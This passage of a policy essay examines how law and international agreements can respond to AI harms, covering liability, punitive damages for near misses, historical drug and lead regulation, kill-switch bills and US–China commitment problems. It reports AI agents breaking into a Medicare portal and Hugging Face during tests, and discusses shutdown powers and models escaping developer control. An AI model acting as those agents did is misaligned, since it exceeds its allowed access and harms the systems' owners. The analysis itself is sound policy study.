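| Value of the measure to society | $5 million | $5 billion |
| Value to the company if victims always sue | $5 million | $500 million |
| Value to the company if victims sue half the time | $2.5 million | $250 million |

If the harm is $1 billion and victims always sue, the company's interests match society's. If victims sue only half the time, courts can correct for this by doubling the damages to $2 billion, which the company can afford.

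Neither remedy works for the $1 trillion harm. A safety measure that cost $1 billion would be worth $5 billion to society, but the company would lose $500 million by paying for it. The company would also gain nothing from halving the size of the disaster without making it less likely, because a $500 billion disaster would still bankrupt it.

The remaining considerations are more mixed. Developers usually know more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability, but their advantage is smaller for disasters that nobody has experienced. Liability also costs little to administer when accidents are rare. However, liability is weak where victims do not know they have been harmed, as in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*,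 the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it. Victims of an open-weight model may also struggle to prove whose model attacked them, or to persuade a court that the original developer should pay for what a stranger did with an altered copy.

Lawmakers can make it easier for victims to sue. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that two bills in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers. In England and Wales, the Law Commission has proposed treating AI systems as products and, where evidence is exceptionally hard to get, presuming that a product was defective unless the company shows otherwise. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT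 Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) notes that the consultation runs until January 2027.

Stronger liability can also do harm. National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025) cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that a surge in liability risk for suppliers of polymers greatly reduced innovation in medical implants. An AI developer could similarly refuse to serve hospitals because a mistake there would be expensive. Lawmakers can weigh these drawbacks against the benefits of stronger liability when the potential harm is $1 billion, but liability alone is too weak when it is $1 trillion.

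Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), concludes that using both is generally best. A safety rule sets a minimum standard of care for firms that the threat of damages would not deter, and liability gives firms a reason to deal with dangers the regulator has missed.

### Insurance and near misses

A law could require AI developers to carry insurance, so that victims would still be compensated if the developer went bankrupt. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect developers and charge more to those with poor precautions. This could work for a $1 billion harm, but is very unlikely to work for a $1 trillion one. American nuclear plants have had a compulsory insurance scheme since 1957, and the industry's pooled cover is about $16 billion, less than 2% of $1 trillion.

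Gabriel Weil, a law professor, accepts that nobody could collect compensation after a large enough catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes making companies pay earlier, through *punitive damages*, which a court adds to the compensation. If an AI system caused a smaller harm that could have been part of something much worse, its developer would pay for both that harm and the catastrophic risk it had taken. Weil therefore rejects, in a commentary for LawAI, the view that tort law (the law of civil wrongs) cannot deal with catastrophic risk.

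Suppose the $100 billion company has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company would pay only a tenth of it, so it has no reason to consider the other $900 million. If the same carelessness causes a near miss once every ten years on average, punitive damages of $9 billion per near miss would make up the difference. If it causes one only every 200 years, the damages would have to be $180 billion, which the company could not pay. On these figures, the proposal works only if near misses are at least nine times as common as the catastrophe.

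Weil recognises this limit in a blog post for LawAI, where he writes that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. Liability also can't easily make a leading developer pay for the carelessness it provokes in rivals trying to catch up. The break-ins of 2026 look like the sort of near miss he has in mind, but an engineered pathogen might give no warning.

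Companies might also learn to avoid near misses without becoming safer. For example, a developer could stop its agents from breaking into other companies during tests but do nothing about what the agents would do with more power. Weil concedes this in a discussion of his forum post *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He proposes basing the punitive damages on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. The principle is sensible, but a jury would find it very hard to apply.

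The US Constitution may be a more immediate obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much larger than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If a near miss caused $100 million of damage, that guideline would allow about $900 million in punitive damages, a tenth of the $9 billion needed in the example.

### What a new law cannot reach

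A legislature that acts after a harm usually cannot punish the people who caused it if they broke no law at the time. The US Constitution forbids *ex post facto* laws, which make an act a crime after somebody has committed it, and the European Convention on Human Rights has a similar ban. If a developer lawfully publishes a dangerous model in March and a legislature makes such releases a crime in June, prosecutors cannot charge the developer for the March release, but they can charge it for continuing to distribute the model in July.

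In Australia, an AI agent got into Medicare's data without breaking any existing law, and OpenAI is not expected to face consequences, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The country's planned AI legislation might cover a similar breach in future.

Civil laws can apply to past conduct. The US Superfund law of 1980 made companies pay to clean up waste they had dumped before the law passed, even if the dumping had been legal. American courts usually apply a civil law to past conduct only if the legislature clearly called for it, and they sometimes strike down laws that impose very unexpected burdens. A similar law could make an AI developer pay for damage from a system it released before the law passed.

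Legislatures often treat products already on the market more leniently than new ones, because companies built them under different rules. As originally adopted, Article 111 of the EU's AI Act exempted most *high-risk* systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff, if they were on the market before 2 August 2026 and their design did not change significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities had until August 2030 to comply, and general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 had until August 2027.

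An exemption for AI systems released before a cut-off date matters more for a downloaded model, which can circulate unchanged for as long as people want it, than for a hosted chatbot that its developer will replace within a year. The cut-off also gives developers a reason to hurry, since a system released the week before it gets better treatment than the same system released the week after.

Courts can sometimes order a company to destroy a model. Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026) describes a new law in New York on companion chatbots for minors. The law lets the state's attorney general seek the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithms trained on it. A company that hosts its model could fully obey such an order, but one that had published the weights could delete only its own copies.

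By the time lawmakers act, the industry may also be strong enough to shape the law. In October 2026 Anthropic privately circulated its own draft of a federal AI safety bill. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft would override some state laws, including California's SB 53, and that safety advocates complained it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act already before Congress. Anthropic said it would update the language on state laws and reconsider the draft's thresholds for action. Developers' knowledge of the risks makes their advice valuable, but they also have an interest in what the law requires.

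Alarm can overcome an industry's resistance, but lawmakers may then draft laws poorly. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, within 45 days of the attacks of September 2001, and Americans argued about some of those powers for the next two decades. In discussing AI, the National Law Review article warns more generally that special interests and legislators' concern for their reputations make a law very hard to amend or repeal.

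### How quickly earlier laws followed harm

In the autumn of 1937, an American company sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous solvent. The company had not tested the mixture for safety, and the law did not require it to. More than 100 people died. The following June, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Lawmakers could build on a drug reform bill that had been before Congress since 1933.

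That law helped protect Americans from thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. A West German company began selling it in 1957 and withdrew it in November 1961. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly asked for more evidence and never approved it, although some patients received samples. Around 10,000 children worldwide were born with defects, but only a few of them were American.

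Congress tightened the law again in October 1962, using a bill by Senator Estes Kefauver, whose investigation had begun with high drug prices. The amendments required companies to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe, although thalidomide's main problem was safety. A bill drafted before a disaster can save time, but it reflects the concerns its drafters had then.

Britain, where doctors had prescribed thalidomide, first set up a voluntary system for reviewing drugs and did not pass its Medicines Act until 1968. West Germany passed a comprehensive drug law in 1976.

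Leaded petrol took far longer to regulate. In October 1924, five workers died after making the lead additive at a refinery in New Jersey. Companies suspended sales the next year, but resumed them after a government committee found no good reason for a ban. For decades the industry paid for most of the research on lead's effects. Congress gave the new Environmental Protection Agency power over fuel additives in 1970, and a complete ban on leaded petrol for ordinary road vehicles took effect in 1996.

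| Case | Time from harm to US law | Was a bill ready? | What stayed unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide | About 8 months, from October 1937 to June 1938 | Yes, since 1933 | More than 100 deaths |
| Thalidomide | About 11 months from the German withdrawal, almost 5 years from the first sales | Yes, since 1961, but largely for other purposes | Birth defects and infant deaths |
| Leaded petrol | 46 years to the first federal power over the additive, 71 to the ban | No comparable bill | Lasting effects on people exposed as children |

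The refinery deaths showed that concentrated lead was dangerous to workers, but they didn't show that exhaust fumes were harming the public. Clear evidence of that harm came much later, so the 46 years include a long period of ignorance as well as delay. But the industry's control of the research probably prolonged that ignorance.

The late laws worked very well in some ways. The 1938 law came too late for those who took the poisoned medicine, but it was already in force when thalidomide appeared. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, largely because petrol contained less lead. The decline helped people born later more than those already exposed. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that more than 170 million living Americans had had harmful levels of lead in their blood as young children.

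These successes depended on being able to stop the supply. The FDA recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons (97.5%) of the poisoned medicine, and each recovered bottle could no longer hurt anyone. Recovering 97.5% of the copies of a published AI model would achieve very little, because anyone who still had a copy could make more.

### The response to the 2026 incidents

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models. The bill proved much harder to pass than to introduce, and most of what followed was investigation or voluntary action.

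| Date in 2026 | Response | What it requires of developers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | California enacts SB 813 and AB 1405 | Creates state systems for certifying AI evaluators and registering AI auditors |
| 29 September | Six technology companies sign a White House accord | Nothing legally enforceable |
| October | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic | The two companies must hand over records |
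| 16 October | US agencies publish ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing | Nothing, because the practices are voluntary |
| 10 November | Australia accepts 18 recommendations after the Medicare breach | Nothing yet |

California passed binding laws only 50 days after OpenAI's disclosure, but its legislators had introduced both bills in 2025. As with the 1938 drug law, the proposals already existed and had supporters. The laws address one of Shavell's concerns, because qualified outside evaluators can supply knowledge that a regulator lacks. But a supply of trustworthy evaluators does not by itself oblige developers to follow their findings.

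*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House accord commits its signatories to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the findings. These measures resemble what a law might require, but a company that ignored them would face no legal penalty. In the same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

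Some senators kept working on a law. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026), sources familiar with talks on a bipartisan bill credit much of the momentum to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic over safety. If they are right, the break-ins themselves did not persuade those senators to negotiate. Public attention to a harm can matter as much for new law as the harm's size, which is a problem when the harm is technical and its victims are companies.

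Existing law also gave officials some power to investigate. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* says the FTC's demands to each company ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, privacy and marketing. The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable if agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone.

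According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, eight state attorneys general and then Texas sued OpenAI in October, alleging that it had misled people about ChatGPT's safety. No court had decided any of those cases by late November. Consumer protection law suits such claims well, but it may be less suited to the harm to Hugging Face, which resulted from a test OpenAI was running privately, regardless of what OpenAI had told its customers.

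Legislatures imposed binding rules on companies sooner when the victims were children. In September, California passed Adam's Law, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have crisis protocols, provide parental controls and undergo outside audits. New York's law on companion chatbots takes effect in January 2027, but neither law would stop an AI agent from breaking into a server.

An Australian parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in October. Kwon said the company had waited to understand the facts before informing anyone and had learned to report sooner, even with partial information. Within a week, the committee advised the government to put independent experts inside leading AI companies, as Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports.

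The government moved fairly quickly after that, but it will not introduce its bill until 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The bill would create a regulator that could test models and impose significant penalties. For now, the published review creates no new duty, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. Even if Parliament passes the bill early in 2027, at least six months will have gone by since the breach.

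In the United States, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on a federal law by 4 December, and lawmakers still disagreed about whether it should override state laws. Four and a half months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. Congress took about eight months to legislate in 1938, so it is too early to call the response slow by historical standards. But the historical pace may be too slow for AI. If open models trail closed ones by about four months, models like those that attacked Hugging Face may already have become available to download while Congress was deciding what to do.

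### Europe's revision of an early law

The EU passed its AI Act before most of the harms it addresses had become clear, and then postponed an important part of it. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery a year later. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The amending law moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

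Companies lacked technical standards showing them how to comply. The first official standard for the AI Act, on quality management, appeared in the EU's Official Journal only on 14 October 2026, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. If the duties had applied in August, companies would have had to work out for themselves what made a good quality management system.

Supporters of waiting can fairly cite this as a case of lawmakers promising more than they could deliver. Companies that prepared on time spent money earlier than they needed to. But the case weakens the claim that early laws are almost impossible to change, because the EU changed this one before the duties applied. The same amendment added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, so legislators used an existing law to respond to newer harms.

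Because of the delay, someone whom a badly designed system wrongly rejects for a job in early 2027 will have less protection than under the original timetable. The European Commission also proposed postponing the cut-off in Article 111 along with the duties, which would exempt more existing systems from them. Most of the resulting harms affect people one at a time, and employers can correct some of them, so a 16-month delay matters less here than it would for a rule about publishing dangerous model weights.

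### Preparing to act late

A legislature that doesn't want to impose strict rules yet can still respond faster after harm occurs if it debates and drafts a bill beforehand. The drug laws and California's two bills suggest that this saves a lot of time. The draft has to address the right danger, however, and Congress now has many bills to choose from. Crowell & Moring describe bills on audits, reporting, lawsuits, shutdown powers and a ban on superintelligence. After a disaster, the bill with the most support might pass even if another would have done more to prevent a repeat.

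Governments can also rehearse their responses to AI incidents. A directive from Virginia's governor calls for a state plan for AI-related cyberattacks and a practice exercise at least once a year, according to Blank Rome. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new caucus of U.S. House members intends to act as a rapid-response body that assesses the causes of AI incidents and informs Congress.

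A *standby power* saves more time, because the legislature authorises officials in advance to act in an emergency. Without one, officials have to use whatever law is available. In 1937 the FDA could seize the poisonous medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. In June 2026 the Commerce Department similarly relied on export controls to restrict Fable 5.

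Three current American proposals would create such a power, with very different conditions. The details of Anthropic's draft come from Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

| Proposal | Who could order a stop | When |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | A developer's activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Secretary | AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents |
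| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | A model creates a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control |

An order under the Kill Switch Act would come after a catastrophe had started, so it could limit the harm but not prevent it. The bill would also require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down, which would have to be in place beforehand. The FRONTIER Act would allow an earlier order but give more discretion to one official, who could misuse it or refuse to use it. Anthropic's draft guards against misuse by involving a judge, but that takes time, and the attack on Hugging Face spread within hours.

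Baker Botts notes that no recently disclosed incident has caused $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. The draft's threshold refers to the risk of such harm, so the government could act before it occurred, but would have to convince a judge that it was coming. None of the three powers would help much once a model's weights were public.

A legislature can make hasty laws easier to correct by giving them a review date or an expiry date. It must renew a law with an expiry date to keep it in force, whereas a law with a review date stays in force unless the legislature changes it. Australia's committee recommended an ongoing parliamentary inquiry that could quickly review new AI regulation.

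An expiry date may fail to remove a law that has gained powerful defenders, and it may remove one that still has a purpose. Congress set 16 provisions of the PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The 1994 federal ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it.

Whether an AI law should have an expiry date or a review date should depend on what could happen if it lapsed. If a reporting requirement lapsed for a month, companies could submit the missing reports once Congress restored it. But a developer could lawfully publish dangerous model weights during a month-long lapse in a ban, and renewing the ban would not bring them back. A review date is safer for that kind of rule.

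## Why agreement between states needs credible commitments and declared positions

A country that bans the publication of dangerous model weights is still exposed to them, because anyone can download weights published abroad. Its government may also hesitate to restrain its own companies in case a rival state uses the time to get ahead. Dealing with both problems requires an agreement between states. For the most capable models, that mainly means the United States and China, which have little reason to trust each other's promises.

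### Why two states may race when neither wants to

Suppose two states each decide whether to restrain their AI developers, so that safety research can keep up, or let them race. In this invented example, the first number in each cell is the outcome's value to state A, and the second is its value to state B.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

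Both states like mutual restraint best. If B restrains its developers, A gets 4 from doing the same and 3 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from restraint and 2 from racing. A therefore does best by doing whatever it expects B to do. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B restraining its developers. Restraint is then worth 4*q* to A, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2, so restraint is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. Two states that both want restraint will still race if each thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will.

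Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to chase a hare alone. Robert Jervis (1978) used it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* to explain how states that want only security can end up in arms races. Reassurance helps in a stag hunt because each state will restrain itself once it trusts the other enough.

Reassurance is not enough if a state would gain more by racing alone than by mutual restraint. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each state would do better by racing whatever the other did, because it would get 5 instead of 4 if the other held back and 2 instead of 0 if the other raced. In this situation, known as the *prisoner's dilemma*, both states would still prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but they would get it only if something made cheating less attractive.

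A government cannot tell which of these games its rival is playing. A state that would get 3 from racing alone may race because it suspects that its rival would get 5, and the rival may race for the same reason. People also disagree about the true values. Someone who thinks the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world would value racing alone far above 5, while someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, would value it far below zero. A government that came to hold the second view would see nothing to gain from winning, so leaders' beliefs about the technology can matter as much as their beliefs about each other.

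### How a promise becomes believable

A state can announce restraint without limiting what it does later, so a state that planned to race would make the same announcement as an honest one. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) argued that people can make a promise or threat believable by giving up some of their own freedom to act. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so the enemy believes it will fight.

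Schelling also gives an example of a promise. A kidnapper has lost his nerve and wants to release his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but once free he would have good reason to talk. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something the kidnapper could use to blackmail him or, if he has nothing to confess, do something shameful in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper can then let him go, because the threat of blackmail gives the victim a reason to stay silent.

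James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to show they mean what they say. They can *sink costs*, by paying in advance for a measure such as mobilising troops, or *tie their hands*, by making statements that will lose them support if they back down. Fearon was writing mainly about threats, but the distinction also applies to promises of restraint.

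The payoffs above show why an advance payment may fail to make a promise credible. Suppose B would get 5 by racing alone, and A will restrain itself only if it believes B's promise to do the same. If A believes the promise, B raises its payoff from 2 to 5 by breaking it, or from 2 to 4 by keeping it. A cheat therefore gains 3 from being believed and an honest state gains only 2, so a payment large enough to deter the cheat would also deter the honest state.

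A penalty for backing down does not have this problem, because it never falls on an honest state. If B would lose *k* by breaking its promise, cheating is worth 5 − *k* and keeping the promise is worth 4, so any penalty above 1 is enough to deter cheating. A would not need to know whether B was honest, provided that somebody would detect cheating and impose the penalty.

A sacrifice made in advance can still make a state's promise credible if it hurts a cheat more than an honest state. For example, a government that has given up on using its weapons loses little by destroying its stockpile, while one that secretly plans to use them loses a lot.

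In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands makes war more likely because neither side can easily back down. A state that promises unconditional restraint runs a different risk, falling behind a rival that races. Suppose A would lose 3 by breaking such a promise and then sees B racing. A gets 0 if it keeps the promise and −1, including that loss, if it joins the race, so it holds back while B pulls ahead. A can avoid this by making a promise that lapses if B races.

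Researchers dispute how large such penalties are in practice. In survey experiments by Michael Tomz (*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, 2007), Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened to use force and backed down than of one who stayed out from the start. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (*The Cost of Empty Threats*, 2011) studied real crises and found that leaders rarely make threats clear enough to commit themselves, and that the public cares more about results than consistency. Jessica Weeks (*Autocratic Audience Costs*, 2008) argues that leaders of many one-party states also risk punishment, from elites who can remove them. That would make some Chinese promises more credible than outsiders assume, but the argument is weaker for a leader with as few visible rivals as Xi Jinping.

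### Costly signals about AI

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applies this theory to AI. It uses a list of four kinds of costly signal, Fearon's two and two more. The examples in the last column are simplified.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks its word | A president publicly rules out letting AI launch nuclear weapons |
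| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens | A government builds an expensive centre for testing AI models |
| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, for as long as the commitment lasts | A state lets foreign inspectors count the chips in its data centres every year |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn some of the money back | A developer makes its models easier to interpret, which later attracts cautious customers |

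One of the paper's cases is Anthropic's decision not to release its chatbot Claude in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took most of the market, so Anthropic lost an opportunity it could not get back. Toner was on OpenAI's board when she and her co-authors praised this restraint, and the paper became part of her dispute with Sam Altman. The delay is a clear example of a sunk cost, but it also shows the limits of one, because it may have shown that Anthropic was sincere but gave OpenAI no reason to wait.

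States also have difficulty signaling restraint in AI. Satellite images can show that a country has cut up its bombers, but a country that has decided not to train a model looks much like one that is training it in secret. A government may therefore have to accept a visible burden, such as admitting inspectors, to get any credit for restraint.

### What a declared position adds

A *declared position* is a public statement of what a state or company will do, will not do, or will do if others act likewise. Without one, rivals have to guess how a state would respond to a new model or a broken promise, and a nervous rival may guess badly. A declaration also gives a country's journalists, legislators and officials a standard for judging their own government.

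Declarations also make conditional offers possible. If A says "we stop if you stop" and B believes it, B expects that if it races, A will soon race too. B must then choose between a payoff of 4 for mutual restraint and 2 for a mutual race. This removes the temptation to race even in the prisoner's dilemma, as long as A can notice a breach and catch up before B's lead is decisive.

Governments have reasons to stay vague, however. Since 1979 the United States has generally declined to say whether it would defend Taiwan, in order to discourage China from invading without making Taiwan so sure of American help that it declares independence. If a government draws a precise line, others may also stop just short of it, as Leicht fears developers would do with a capability trigger.

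Openness about capabilities can be harmful too. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) model teams that can skimp on safety to finish first. In their model, the race becomes more dangerous as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners. This is an argument for keeping secret how far ahead one is, but it doesn't weaken the case for stating clearly what one would do in return for restraint.

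Ambiguity generally suits threats better than promises. An even chance of war with the United States may be enough to deter an invasion, because war would be so damaging. In the stag hunt above, however, each state needs to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival will keep its promise, so an even chance is not enough.

A clear declaration can also backfire if nobody believes it, or if the state that made it fails to act on it. In 2012 President Barack Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a "red line". After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, he did not strike. The threat still had some effect, because Syria then agreed to surrender its declared stockpile, about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017, and critics of Obama argue that other governments learned to discount American warnings. Scholars dispute how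 much a state's reputation from one crisis affects the next.

### The renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He did not make this conditional on Soviet action. By 1973 the United States had destroyed its stocks and converted part of Fort Detrick, its main research centre, to cancer research. The United States and the Soviet Union were among the first to sign the Biological Weapons Convention when it opened for signature in April 1972.

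Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons added little to the arsenal of a country that already had nuclear weapons, and worried that an American programme would teach poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. So giving up biological weapons was the best choice for the United States whatever other countries did, which made its promise to do so easy to keep.

The declaration had an effect at home. In 1975 a Senate committee led by Frank Church found that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order. The amount was tiny compared with the stocks the army had destroyed, but because the president had stated the rule publicly, the committee could call officials to explain the breach.

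The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme while the Biological Weapons Convention was coming into force. It set up Biopreparat, which used civilian research as a cover and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas (2012) tell this history in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

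Destroying weapons stocks should hurt a state that plans to cheat more than an honest one, but the American destruction did not convince its most important audience, the Soviet Union. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. The United States may have contributed to this disbelief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that American intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret programme. If he is right, one part of the government was undermining a true declaration made by another.

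Even a declaration that the Soviet Union believed might not have changed its behaviour. The treaty had no inspections or penalties, so a state that saw an advantage in cheating had little to fear. The United States could risk being wrong about its rival because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A government that restrained its AI developers could not count on a similar safeguard if a rival's secret lead in AI proved decisive.

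### The Montreal Protocol

In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals such as Freon, and they later agreed to phase them out completely. Every country in the United Nations has now joined the agreement, production of the controlled chemicals has fallen by almost 99%, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

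The United States, the largest user of CFCs, had strong reasons to take part. According to American government estimates that Sunstein cites in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the Montreal Protocol would bring the country benefits of almost $3.6 trillion, largely from preventing skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. Cutting CFCs unilaterally would still have brought benefits of about $1.4 trillion, so the United States stood to gain from restraint even if no other country joined it, as it did with biological weapons.

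Other governments might still have left the cuts to the United States, so the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol made staying out less attractive. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries that did not join, and later to stop selling to them. The protocol would take effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country had to make cuts until most of the large users had agreed to do the same. In 1990 richer members set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for substitutes, and China and India joined within about two years. In *Environment and Statecraft*, Scott Barrett (2003) credits the trade restrictions in particular with making it in each country's interest to join once enough others had.

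| | Biological weapons | Ozone |
|---|---|---|
| Was restraint worthwhile for the United States on its own? | Yes | Yes |
| What did outsiders lose? | Nothing automatic | Trade in CFCs with members |
| What did reluctant states gain by joining? | Little | Money for substitutes, and continued trade |
| What happened? | The other superpower cheated for two decades | Almost complete phase-out |

An agreement on AI could use trade penalties, as the ozone agreement did, because a few countries control most of the supply of advanced chips and could refuse to sell them to states that stayed out. But CFCs had close substitutes, and no country expected to dominate the world by continuing to use them. If governments see advanced AI as a decisive advantage, the penalties would have to be much larger than a loss of trade in one product.

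### What Washington and Beijing have declared about AI

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because neither government has much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war, and outsiders had no way to check it.

China and the United States began broader talks in September 2026. They held the first dialogue on AI as part of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Xi then visited Washington, and each government published its own list of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American list, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

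| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Also agreed | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

President Donald Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence" and, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, claimed that Xi seemed to like the name. According to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the phrase used by the US side". The difference in terms is harmless while the talks create no duties. But if a later agreement required each side to report "SI incidents", a government that wanted to conceal a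 break-in by ordinary AI agents could claim that nothing superintelligent was involved.

The incident channel also needs rules about when to use it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. On 19 November the governments still had to settle the details, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Even once the channel is set up, it will work only if the side being contacted answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, therefore want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before an emergency.

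Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the preparations, described a fairly ambitious agenda. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that future talks could cover agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a November speech in which Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. These are sensible places to start, because both governments would benefit from better tests and fewer armed terrorists, and neither would have to slow down.

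### What the November exchange produced

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The Korea Times had taken the promised exchange to mean this meeting. The meeting's most specific result was a spoken understanding about military AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

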